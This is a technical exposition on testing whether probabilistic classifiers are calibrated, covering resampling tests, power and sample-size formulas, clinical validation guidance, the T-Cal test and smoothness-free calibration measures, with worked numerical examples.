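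For these reasons, Vaicenavicius and colleagues object to the common practice of ranking models by estimated ECE. In an extreme example, one forecaster predicts 0 or 1 and is always right, while another always predicts 50% for an event that happens half the time. Both are calibrated, but when ECE is estimated from a single prediction, it is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

### Simulating the null

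No standard table gives the distribution of the estimated ECE for a calibrated model, because it depends on the model's outputs and on the bins. But an evaluator can simulate it, since the null specifies exactly how outcomes arise: an output of 0.7 leads to the event with probability 0.7. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, used this idea to draw bars on calibration plots that show how far the observed frequencies would stray if the forecasts were reliable. Vaicenavicius and colleagues turned the procedure, called consistency resampling, into a test:

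1. Compute the estimated ECE, or any other statistic, on the real data.
2. Draw n outputs at random, with replacement, from the model's n outputs.
3. For each drawn output p, generate an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the same statistic on the artificial data, with the same binning rule.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for instance 1,000.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

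The model that got 84 out of 100 answers right at an output of 0.9 has an estimated ECE of 0.06. A calibrated model would have an estimated ECE at least that large if it got 84 or fewer right, or 96 or more. This would happen 6.4% of the time, so the simulated p-value would be close to 0.064.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that the procedure works with any statistic and any form of calibration, including calibration of the whole list of class probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues skip step 2 and keep the model's actual outputs. In a toy example with a per-class ECE of 0.179, they obtained a p-value of 0.016 from 1,000 artificial data sets.

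According to *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022), consistency resampling rejected calibrated models too often in experiments with ten classes. Step 2 is a likely cause, because drawing with replacement repeats some outputs and omits others, so the artificial cases fall into fewer bins. Each occupied bin then holds more cases, which makes the chance differences smaller and the real ECE look large by comparison. If the cases are independent, the evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the outputs fixed, because the real and artificial outcomes then have exactly the same distribution under the null.

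Simulation also makes more flexible tests practical. Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration of Mean Estimates*, discuss a likelihood ratio test that replaces Cox's straight line with whichever non-decreasing curve fits best. This test can detect many bends that Cox's misses, but its statistic does not follow a chi-square distribution, and the limiting theory is too cumbersome for practical use. Delong and Wüthrich see the need for simulation as an obstacle to wide use, but simulation is easy for yes/no outcomes because each artificial data set requires only n random draws and one new fit.

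Vaicenavicius and colleagues also prefer these p-values to ECE estimates for comparing models. But a p-value reflects how easy an error is to detect as well as how large it is. With 100 cases, an error of 0.06 is 2 standard deviations at an output of 0.9 but only 1.2 at an output of 0.5. If two models have the same error, the one with more extreme outputs will usually have the lower p-value.

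## Sample size and the power to detect a given error

An evaluator can work out before collecting any data how many outcomes a test needs. Suppose a model always outputs p0, the true frequency of the event is a lower value p1, and the n outcomes are independent. If the model were calibrated, the observed frequency would be approximately normal with mean p0 and standard deviation √(p0(1 − p0)/n). A two-sided test with size α therefore rejects calibration when the observed frequency falls below

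p0 − z(1−α/2) × √(p0(1 − p0)/n),

where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. (The test also rejects frequencies far above p0, but an overconfident model almost never produces them.) In reality the observed frequency has mean p1 and standard deviation √(p1(1 − p1)/n). The test has power 1 − β if its threshold lies z(1−β) of these standard deviations above p1. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for n gives

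n = [z(1−α/2) × √(p0(1 − p0)) + z(1−β) × √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)².

For a 5% test with 80% power, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84. If a model outputs 0.9 and is right 85% of the time,

n = (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 316.

A one-sided test for overconfidence uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and needs about 250 outcomes. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook for engineers, uses the same normal approximation to test the share of defective products.

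| Overconfidence, in percentage points | Output 0.9, two-sided | Output 0.9, one-sided | Output 0.5, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,248 | 5,728 | 19,620 |
| 2 | 1,856 | 1,471 | 4,904 |
| 5 | 316 | 253 | 783 |
| 10 | 86 | 69 | 194 |
| 20 | 24 | 20 | 47 |

Halving the error roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. The bottom row is a rough guide because the normal approximation is poor in small samples. With 24 outcomes, the exact two-sided binomial test has 61% power to detect a 20-point error at a stated probability of 0.9.

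The next table gives the probability that a model passes the exact two-sided test when it always outputs 0.9.

| True frequency of right answers | 50 outcomes | 100 outcomes | 500 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.89 | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.88 | 93% | 91% | 74% |
| 0.85 | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 19% | practically 0 |
| 0.70 | 4% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

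With 100 outcomes, a model that is overconfident by five points passes a calibration test two times out of three. With 500 outcomes it usually fails, but a model off by only one point still passes almost as often as a calibrated one. Passing on 500 outcomes is therefore good evidence that a model isn't off by ten points, but it barely helps rule out an error of one point.

Comparing two models requires a separate sample size calculation. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) measured how many labelled answers are needed to show that a base language model has a lower ten-bin ECE than its instruction-tuned version. A sample size was sufficient if at least 97.5% of random subsets of that size ranked the two models correctly. In one case, this required 750 of 9,741 answers.

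### Directed and general tests

When a model outputs many different values, the power also depends on how the test combines the errors. Suppose the outputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and for each output the event happens five percentage points less often than predicted. An evaluator could use a test of the total error alone, which checks mean calibration, Cox's test, or the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten bins.

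The power of a chi-square test depends on its degrees of freedom and on the noncentrality,

λ = Σ n_j (c_j − p_j)² / (p_j(1 − p_j)),

where bin j has n_j cases, an output of p_j and a true frequency of c_j. This is the sum of the squared true errors, each measured against the chance variation in its bin. For 80% power at the 5% level, λ must be 7.85 with one degree of freedom, 9.63 with two and 16.24 with ten. The requirement grows because every extra bin adds chance variation to the statistic, so the rejection threshold has to rise, from 3.84 with one degree of freedom to 18.31 with ten.

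| Test | Outcomes for 80% power | Power with 770 outcomes | Power with 770 outcomes if the error alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, one-sided | 610 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Total error, two-sided | 770 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Cox | 950 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, ten bins | 1,600 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the last column, the outputs alternate from bin to bin between five points too high and five points too low. The directed tests have almost no power against this pattern, while the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does as well as before. An evaluator with good reason to expect overconfidence in one direction can test for it with fewer than half as many outcomes, but risks missing other kinds of error.

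In *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, Lemeshow (2018) reports simulations in which the power of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rises with the sample size and falls with the number of groups. Lemeshow also warns that with fewer than six groups the test will almost always indicate that the model fits. These findings are compatible because opposite errors can cancel within very wide groups.

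Errors confined to one region are even harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is overconfident, by five points, only on the 100 answers with an output of 0.9. A test of those 100 answers alone has a power of 33%. A test on all ten bins has less power, because the nine calibrated bins add only noise. Flexible tests can need very large samples when the miscalibration is mild. In simulations by Delong and Wüthrich, the likelihood ratio test based on a non-decreasing curve reliably detected a large miscalibration with more than 10,000 cases, but its power against a small one was about 60% even with 50,000.

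### Extreme outputs and rare events

Detecting an error of one percentage point takes 19,620 outcomes at an output of 0.5, 7,248 at 0.9 and 979 at 0.99, because outcomes vary less when their probability is near 0 or 1. But a one-point error matters more at 0.99, where a model that is right 98% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as its output implies.

The comparison reverses if the evaluator wants to detect a doubled error rate. The formula gives 86 outcomes at an output of 0.9, 979 at 0.99 and 9,910 at 0.999. The required sample grows roughly tenfold with each further nine because the test always needs enough outcomes for a calibrated model to make nine or ten mistakes, and those mistakes become ten times rarer. The normal approximation slightly understates the required sample here. An exact test needs about twelve expected mistakes, or about 1,200 answers at 0.99.

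The same arithmetic applies to rare events. If a screening model gives every patient a 1% risk, a test needs about 1,200 patients, only about 24 of whom will have the disease, to reliably detect that the true risk is 2%. The approximations behind the tests can also fail. Lemeshow notes that this often happens to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test when the event is rare. For the tests based on running sums, Sadatsafavi and Petkau found that their minimum total variance of 30 corresponded to 40 events when the event rate was about 16%, and to 72 events when it was 50%. In smaller samples these tests tended to reject calibrated models less than 5% of the time, which also reduces their power.

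For the calibration intercept and slope, precision depends on two properties of the outputs. Write T for the total variance Σp(1 − p), and V for the variance of the outputs' log-odds, with each case weighted by p(1 − p). If the model is calibrated, the standard errors are approximately

SE(intercept, with the slope held at 1) = 1/√T,

SE(slope) = 1/√(T × V).

With 100 outputs at each of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, T is 57, V is 1.08 and the slope has a standard error of 0.13. If the outputs were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, T would rise to 74.5, but V would fall to 0.027 and the standard error would be 0.71. The second set could be used to test whether the outputs are right on average, but it would provide almost no information about the slope.

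In *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) calculated how many patients are needed to validate a medical model. They measured the spread of the model's outputs by the C-statistic, the probability that a patient who has the event was given a higher risk than one who does not. For an event rate of 10% and a standard error of 0.15 for the slope, an evaluator needs 2,020 patients if the C-statistic is 0.64 but only 510 if it is 0.80. When events are rarer, the evaluator needs more patients, although fewer of them need to have the event. With a C-statistic of 0.72 and a target standard error of 0.1, their simulations required 1,980 patients (198 events) at an event rate of 10% and 940 patients (282 events) at 30%.

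### Outcomes that come in clusters

All these figures assume independent outcomes, but outcomes often come in clusters, such as questions about the same document or patients from the same hospital. Suppose each cluster has m outcomes, each with variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of a cluster's total is then

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

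The factor in brackets is the design effect. It multiplies the variance that independent outcomes would have, so n clustered outcomes carry as much information about the average as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, ten about each of 50 documents, and always outputs 0.9. If ρ, the correlation between answers about the same document, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the effective sample size is 179. An evaluator who ignores the clustering will reject a calibrated model about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing for the clustering keeps the false rejection rate at 5% but reduces power. A model that is right 85% of the time then passes about 41% of the time, compared with 9% for 500 independent answers.

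Restoring 80% power takes 316 × 2.8 ≈ 885 answers, if the extra questions come from new documents. More questions about the same 50 documents would not reach 80% power, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, here 50/0.2 = 250, which is below the required 316. With one question per document, 316 documents would be enough.

### Sample sizes for validating risk models

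In medicine, researchers usually test a published risk model on new patients before recommending it, which is called external validation. A common rule asks for at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who do not. According to Pavlou and colleagues, one source of the rule was a 2005 power calculation by Vergouwe and colleagues, for 80% power at the 5% level to detect, for example, a difference of 0.1 in the C-statistic. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) evaluated six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large data set. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

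Validation samples with 100 or 200 events are often too small to assess calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validations of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, generating outcomes so that the model was calibrated. The 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events, so a typical interval might run from 0.77 to 1.23, and 0.33 wide with 200 events. A width of 0.2 required 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had the event.

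The current guidance, by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replaces the rule with a calculation for each model. The researcher specifies the expected event rate, the distribution of the model's outputs and its expected performance, then chooses a target width for the confidence interval of each performance measure. The largest of the resulting sample sizes is the one to use. Riley and colleagues worked through a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19, where 43% of patients deteriorate:

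| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to expected events | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
| C-statistic | 0.1 | 347 |
| Standardised net benefit at a risk threshold of 0.3 | 0.2 | 407 |

The calibration slope determines the required sample size, as it did for Snell and colleagues. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval to a width of 0.2 would require 2,137 patients, which Riley and colleagues consider hard to justify because the calibration curve would become only slightly more precise.

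The guidance targets precision instead of power because the purpose of a validation is usually to find out how well the model performs. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* that such studies "are not generally hypothesis-driven". A narrow interval is informative whether or not it includes 1, while a non-significant test from a small study may reflect either good calibration or too little data. Pavlou and colleagues also recommend precision for most validations, but they keep power calculations for studies that test a specific claim, such as whether a model has deteriorated since its development. An auditor who must pass or fail a model is also testing a specific claim, so power calculations are appropriate there.

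Choosing a sample size for a target interval width is similar to choosing it for power, because the width determines the smallest error the study can reliably detect. A slope interval of width 0.3 means a standard error of about 0.077, and a two-sided test has 80% power against a departure of 2.8 standard errors. The 949 patients therefore give 80% power against a slope of about 0.79. With that slope and an intercept of 0, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.85, the same error that takes 316 outcomes to detect when every output is 0.9. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of width is subjective.

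A calibration curve can be bent even when its slope is estimated precisely. Riley and colleagues therefore advise researchers to simulate a hundred or more data sets of the planned size from a calibrated model and draw all the calibration curves on one plot. With 100 covid-19 patients, the curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1 at an output of 0.9. With 949, the spread was 0.05 to 0.15 wide in most regions.

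Another weakness is that the calculation assumes the model's expected performance is known and guarantees the target width only on average. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' method averages over plausible values of that performance and can find the sample size that reaches the target width with, say, 90% probability. They also calculated how much patients would gain from knowing the covid-19 model's net benefit more precisely, and considerably smaller samples were enough by that criterion.

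### Power computed from the result

When a test doesn't reject calibration, some researchers check whether it had enough power by putting the observed frequency into the power formula as if it were the true one. For the model that got 84 out of 100 right at an output of 0.9, the two-sided test gave p = 0.08. If the true frequency were 0.84, the test would reject 43% of the time, so its "observed power" is 43%.

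Hoenig and Heisey (2001) prove in *The Abuse of Power* that observed power, which is the power calculated as if the true effect equalled the observed one, adds no information to the p-value. For a one-sided test on a normal statistic, let z_obs be the observed value and z_α the rejection threshold. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z_obs), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the observed power is 1 − Φ(z_α − z_obs). Both depend on the data only through z_obs, so either one determines the other. A result exactly at the threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and a result below the threshold always has less.

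Using observed power to support the null leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a second model gets 89 out of 100 right, so that p = 0.83 and the observed power is 6%. Someone who treats a non-significant result as stronger evidence for the null when observed power is higher would conclude that the data support calibration better for the first model, which got 84 right, than for the second, even though 89 is much closer to the expected 90.

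Computing the power against a fixed error after seeing the result can mislead in a similar way. The 84 right answers out of 100 are more compatible with a true frequency of 0.77 than with 0.9, but the test did not reject 0.9. Because the test has a power of 94% against 0.77, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model must be better than that. The power is calculated over all the results the test might have produced, so it doesn't reflect how close this one came to rejection. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals instead, or an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the error is large.

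*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still lists the practice as a common error. In *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, Schmidt (2025) shows that observed power does not indicate how precise an estimate is. The example compares two estimates of a treatment's effect on the rate of an event, where a ratio of 1 means no effect. Both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%, but one has a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91 and is nearly uninformative, while the other has an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out any effect of practical importance.

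Power can still describe a finished study if the alternatives are chosen without using its data. Hait (2026) recommends in *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* that researchers report power over a range of effects they can justify independently of the result. For the test on 100 answers, these powers are the same whether the model got 84 or 89 right.

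## Miscalibration that tests cannot detect

Every sample size in the previous section depends on an assumed pattern of error, such as the same overconfidence at every output. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the pattern, no sample is large enough to guarantee detecting bad miscalibration, because any test, however many outcomes it uses, will reject some badly miscalibrated models hardly more often than calibrated ones.

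Suppose a model spreads its outputs evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and never repeats one. Suppose also that this range is divided into ten billion stripes, and a coin toss for each stripe decides whether the true frequency is above or below the output throughout it. The error grows from zero at one edge of the stripe to 0.2 in the middle and shrinks back to zero at the other edge, which keeps the calibration curve continuous and makes the ECE 0.1.

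An evaluator now collects 10,000 outcomes. The chance that at least two of them come from the same stripe is about 0.5%. If no two do, each outcome depends on a different coin toss. In the middle of a stripe near 0.5, for example, the event has probability 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the toss, which averages to 0.5. The outcomes then have exactly the distribution they would have if the model were calibrated. A 5% test therefore rejects at most 5.5% of the time on average over the coin tosses, so its power against at least one of these curves is at most 5.5%.

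Grouping the cases into bins doesn't reveal the miscalibration, because a bin wide enough to hold 100 outcomes covers a hundred million stripes, and the positive and negative errors in it cancel.

Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator assumes only that the calibration curve is continuous, no test can guarantee power above its size against all curves with an error of at least 0.1, for any number of outcomes. (Their measure counts both classes, so 0.1 corresponds to an ECE of 0.05.) A test of size 5% therefore guarantees no more power than a rule that ignores the data and rejects 5% of models at random.

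Their proof uses sine waves instead of coin tosses. For i = 1, 2, ..., M, the i-th curve is

g_i(u) = u + √(u(1 − u)/3) × sin(2πi(u − 1/4)) for outputs u between 1/4 and 3/4,

and g_i(u) = u elsewhere. The outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each curve has an ECE of about 0.09. Let L be the likelihood ratio averaged over the M curves, that is, how many times more probable the data are under these curves than under calibration. Averaged over the curves, the power of any test exceeds its size by at most √(E(L²) − 1), where the expectation assumes a calibrated model. In the expansion of L², each pair of different curves contributes exactly 1, because the product of two different waves averages zero, and each curve paired with itself contributes (13/12)^n. Therefore

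E(L²) − 1 = [(13/12)^n − 1] / M.

For any fixed number of outcomes, n, the amount by which a test's average power can exceed its significance level shrinks toward zero as the number of curves, M, grows. With 100 outcomes and 30 million curves, no test at the 5% level has average power above 6%.

With enough data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests detect any departure from calibration. The sample size they need depends on how fast the calibration curve oscillates, and no single size works for all curves. Nobody expects a real model's curve to oscillate billions of times, but anyone who concludes from a passed test that a model's ECE is small relies on an assumption about the curve that the same data cannot check.

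### The T-Cal test

Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, assumes that the error c(z) − z is Hölder smooth. With smoothness s = 1, the error at two outputs can differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. With s below 1, it can differ by at most L times the distance raised to the power s, which allows rougher curves. With s between 1 and 2, a similar limit applies to the slope of the error curve.

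The test groups the outputs into bins and estimates the average squared error. For yes/no outcomes, write e = Y − f(X) for the error in one case and n_j for the number of cases in bin j. The statistic is

T = (1/n) × Σ (1/n_j) × [(Σe)² − Σe²],

where the outer sum runs over the bins and the inner sums over the cases in a bin. Subtracting Σe² leaves only products of errors from different cases. If the model is calibrated, these products average zero, and if the true frequency in the bin is off by r, they average r².

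The model that got 84 of 100 answers right at an output of 0.9 has an error of 0.1 for each right answer and −0.9 for each wrong one, so Σe = −6 and Σe² = 13.8. Without the subtraction, the statistic would be 36/10,000 = 0.0036, the square of the observed gap of 0.06. Subtracting Σe² gives T = (36 − 13.8)/10,000 = 0.0022, which corresponds to a calibration error of 0.047. For a calibrated model, (Σe)² and Σe² both average 9, so T averages zero.

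Without this correction, a miscalibrated model can look better than a calibrated one. Lee and colleagues construct an underconfident model whose outputs are too close to 0.5. Its outcomes vary less than the outputs imply, so chance contributes less to the uncorrected statistic, and this reduction is larger than the amount the miscalibration adds. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, this model's uncorrected statistic was lower on average than a calibrated model's.

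The number of bins follows from balancing noise against cancellation. With K classes, the output has K − 1 free dimensions. Suppose the evaluator cuts each into m slices, making m^(K−1) bins. In a calibrated model, each bin adds a random amount of order 1/n to T, so T typically strays from zero by about m^((K−1)/2)/n. A miscalibrated model with a typical error of ε raises T by about ε², provided the errors don't cancel within bins. Smoothness limits the loss from cancellation to errors of about m^(−s). To be detectable, ε must therefore exceed both m^(−s) and the square root of m^((K−1)/2)/n. The two limits are equal, and ε is smallest, at

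m ≈ n^(2/(4s+K−1)), which gives ε of order n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)).

| Classes and smoothness | Slices per dimension, 10,000 cases | Smallest detectable error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed output | – | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| K = 2, s = 2 | 7 | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times |
| K = 2, s = 1 | 39 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| K = 2, s = 1/2 | 464 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| K = 3, s = 1 | 21 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
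| K = 10, s = 1 | 4 | n^(−2/13) | 91 times |

With two classes and s = 1, not knowing the shape of the curve makes miscalibration only modestly harder to detect. With ten classes, it makes full calibration impractical to test, because even four slices per dimension give 262,144 bins, far more than the 10,000 cases. This is a practical reason to test only the top prediction or one class at a time, which brings K back to 2.

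Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on these rates, using bumps of random sign that resemble the stripes above but are low and wide enough to satisfy the smoothness condition. The theorems give rates rather than sample sizes because the constants depend on s, L and the distribution of the outputs. They also assume that every bin receives a fair share of the cases, which is doubtful for classifiers whose top probabilities are mostly close to 1. The limit on false rejections holds without these assumptions, and only the power guarantee depends on them. However, the threshold in the theorem is so cautious that Lee and colleagues recommend simulating one instead.

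In practice, nobody knows s. The adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8, 16 and more bins per dimension, divides the 5% significance level among these tests, and rejects calibration if any test does. With two classes and 10,000 cases, there are 24 tests, each at a level of about 0.2%. Not knowing s raises the smallest detectable error only slightly. The error has the same order as if s were known and the sample were smaller by a factor of √(ln n), which means about 3,300 cases instead of 10,000.

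### T-Cal on simulated and real models

Lee and colleagues compared T-Cal with a version of Cox's test and a test based on the estimated ECE with a fixed number of bins. They used simulated models whose calibration curve oscillates around the diagonal, with samples of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. T-Cal missed the miscalibration far less often, and it could detect faster oscillations as the sample grew. The other two tests gained little from extra data, because the errors kept cancelling within their bins or along their fitted line. The setup favoured T-Cal, because it was given the correct value of s and the miscalibration was of a kind that the other tests detect poorly. A directed test would need less data than T-Cal to detect plain overconfidence.

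They also applied the adaptive version to three neural networks trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers used 2,000 test images to recalibrate each network's top probabilities by one of five methods and the other 8,000 to test the recalibrated outputs, but they tested the original outputs on all 10,000. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, polynomial scaling fits a polynomial, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve. Histogram binning and scaling-binning produce a small set of distinct outputs. The table gives each model's estimated ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, and the test result at the 5% level.

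| Recalibration | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02%, rejected | 2.23%, rejected | 2.13%, rejected |
| Platt scaling | 2.32%, rejected | 1.78%, rejected | 1.71%, rejected |
| Polynomial scaling | 1.71%, rejected | 1.29%, rejected | 0.90%, not rejected |
| Isotonic regression | 1.16%, rejected | 0.62%, rejected | 1.13%, not rejected |
| Histogram binning | 0.97%, rejected | 1.12%, rejected | 1.28%, rejected |
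| Scaling-binning | 1.94%, rejected | 1.21%, rejected | 1.67%, rejected |

After isotonic regression, the test rejected calibration for ResNet-50, which had an estimated ECE of 0.62%, but not for VGG-19, which had an estimated ECE of 1.13%.

A low estimated ECE can hide real errors. With fifteen bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, and an accurate classifier puts most of its outputs there. Suppose 3,500 answers have an output of 0.95 and are right 96.5% of the time, while another 3,500 have an output of 0.99 and are right 97.5% of the time. The errors of +1.5 and −1.5 points cancel, so the bin adds nothing to the estimate. But each error is at least four standard deviations from zero, and T-Cal puts the two groups in separate bins once it uses 32 bins.

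A higher estimate can also be mostly noise. If the remaining 1,000 answers were spread over a dozen lower bins, chance alone would add about half a percentage point to the estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. T-Cal subtracts the expected contribution of chance. It also sets a lower threshold for a model with more outputs near 1, where outcomes vary less.

The test may have missed a real error in VGG-19, so these two results don't show that VGG-19 is better calibrated than ResNet-50.

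Such reversals also occurred on larger data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network ResNet-56 passed with an estimated ECE of 1.84% after Platt scaling but failed with 1.57% after scaling-binning. On ImageNet, where the recalibrated models were tested on 40,000 images, the model with the lowest estimate, 0.46%, failed.

### Measures that need no smoothness assumption

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a smooth curve can test a different measure of miscalibration. Many measures share the form

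the largest value of E[w(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] over a set of allowed weight functions w.

For the ECE, w may be any function between −1 and 1, so it can follow the sign of the error however often that sign changes, which makes the ECE impossible to estimate without assumptions. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) give a precise limit on how accurately the average squared error can be estimated. If the model's possible outputs fill some interval around a value c, then for every estimator and every sample size there is a population in which the estimator is wrong on average by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5. A population where half the outcomes are 1 at random looks the same as one where a very finely striped rule fixes each outcome at 0 or 1. No estimator can be close in both, because the average squared error is 0 in the first and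 0.25 in the second.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error, which restricts w to intervals:

the largest value of |E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I}]| over all intervals I.

The cutoff error is the population version of the Kuiper statistic. It avoids the impossibility result by not counting errors that alternate too fast to detect, so it is practically zero for the model with ten billion stripes. Rossellini and colleagues argue that users lose little by ignoring these errors. If a person acts whenever the output exceeds a threshold, no other non-decreasing rule can reduce the expected loss by more than twice the cutoff error. A rule that exploited the stripes would be absurd, like carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. It would also be useless, since nobody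 could learn the stripes from the data.

For any model and any population, the cutoff error can be estimated to within 22.4/√n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of outcomes. This bound is loose, at 0.22 with 10,000 outcomes, and falls to 0.01 only with about five million. With 10,000 outcomes, the Kuiper test of exact calibration has a rejection threshold of at most 0.0125, but that threshold is valid only under the exact null and cannot be used to show that an error is small.

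The distance from calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, is the smallest average change in a model's outputs that would make it perfectly calibrated. It can be tiny when the ECE is large. Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and a model outputs 0.749 on every rainy day and 0.751 on every dry one. Changing every output to 0.75 would calibrate the model, so the distance is at most 0.001, but the ECE is 0.376. Someone who prepares for rain when the output is at least 0.75 would be wrong every day. Rossellini and colleagues use essentially this example to show that a model can have a small distance from calibration and still lead to bad decisions.

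They nevertheless count the distance as testable, but an evaluator who sees only outputs and outcomes cannot estimate the true distance to better than a quadratic factor, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. The true distance also depends on the inputs, so no amount of data on outputs and outcomes can settle whether it is of the order of 0.1 or of its square, 0.01. The nearest calibrated model may give different outputs for two cases to which the original gave the same output, and the evaluator can't tell whether the inputs allow this.

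An evaluator can estimate the smooth calibration error, for which the weight w may change no faster than the output. It is within a factor of two of the lower distance, the smallest distance compatible with the outputs and outcomes. A smooth calibration error of 0.01 is compatible with a true distance between 0.005 and 0.28, according to the inequalities that Rossellini and colleagues quote. Gopalan and colleagues also studied the upper distance, the largest distance compatible with the same information. Estimating it to better than a quadratic factor requires a sample that grows with the number of distinct outputs.

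Showing the evaluator the inputs gives only limited help. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that with N possible inputs, estimating the distance to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε outcomes, and N is enormous for photographs or text. But about 1/ε³ outcomes, whatever the value of N, are enough to ensure that the distance computed from the sample exceeds the true distance by no more than ε. A large distance in the sample is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one is weak evidence of calibration. Qiao also shows that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the whole population.

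Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, published in September 2026, is closer to the ECE. The evaluator sorts the cases by output, multiplies each error by the next one, adds up the products and divides by n. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same output, so each product estimates the squared error at that output, as in T-Cal with two cases per bin. The expected value of this statistic lies between zero and the average squared error. It falls short of the average squared error by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the error curve, the sum of all its rises and falls.

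In one example, the calibration error alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, so the average squared error is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, the expected value of rankECE is at least 0.0379, whereas the ten-bin version cannot exceed 0.016, even with unlimited data. RankECE also fails if the error oscillates much too fast for the number of cases.

To test for exact calibration with the ranking test, the evaluator multiplies the statistic by √n, divides it by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)², and rejects at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. The test needs no bins, but it has less power than T-Cal against errors that vary slowly. With 10,000 outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has a 50% chance of rejecting when the typical error is about 5.5 percentage points. T-Cal with 39 bins has the same chance at about 1.7 points if the errors vary slowly. Halving the detectable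 error takes 16 times as much data with the ranking test and 5.7 times as much with T-Cal at s = 1.

### Models with few distinct outputs

A test cannot detect the stripes because no two outcomes share an output. If a model outputs only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, equally often, 10,000 cases provide about 1,100 outcomes at each value, and the evaluator can compare each observed frequency with the output. The calibration curve between 0.3 and 0.4 is irrelevant because the model never outputs a value in that range. Lee and colleagues therefore used binomial tests instead of T-Cal for the two recalibration methods that produce a small set of outputs.

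The noise calculation for T-Cal shows how the number of distinct outputs limits what the test can detect. With k equally common outputs and one bin for each, the smallest error detectable from n cases is of order k^(1/4)/√n. For a fixed k, halving that error takes four times the data, as for a single fixed probability. When k reaches n², the expected number of pairs of cases with the same output is only about 0.5, and the test can detect almost nothing. A theorem by Rossellini and colleagues contains the same limit. When outcomes are noisy, any procedure that builds a model from n cases and guarantees a low ECE in every population must usually produce a model that takes at most n² values on most cases. Platt scaling of a continuous output cannot offer this guarantee.

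Widely spaced outputs also rule out cases like the rain model, whose two outputs differed by only 0.002. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if distinct outputs are at least b apart, the distance from calibration is at least b/(1 + b) times the ECE. For example, a model with outputs in steps of 0.1 and an ECE of 0.11 is at least 0.01 from calibration.

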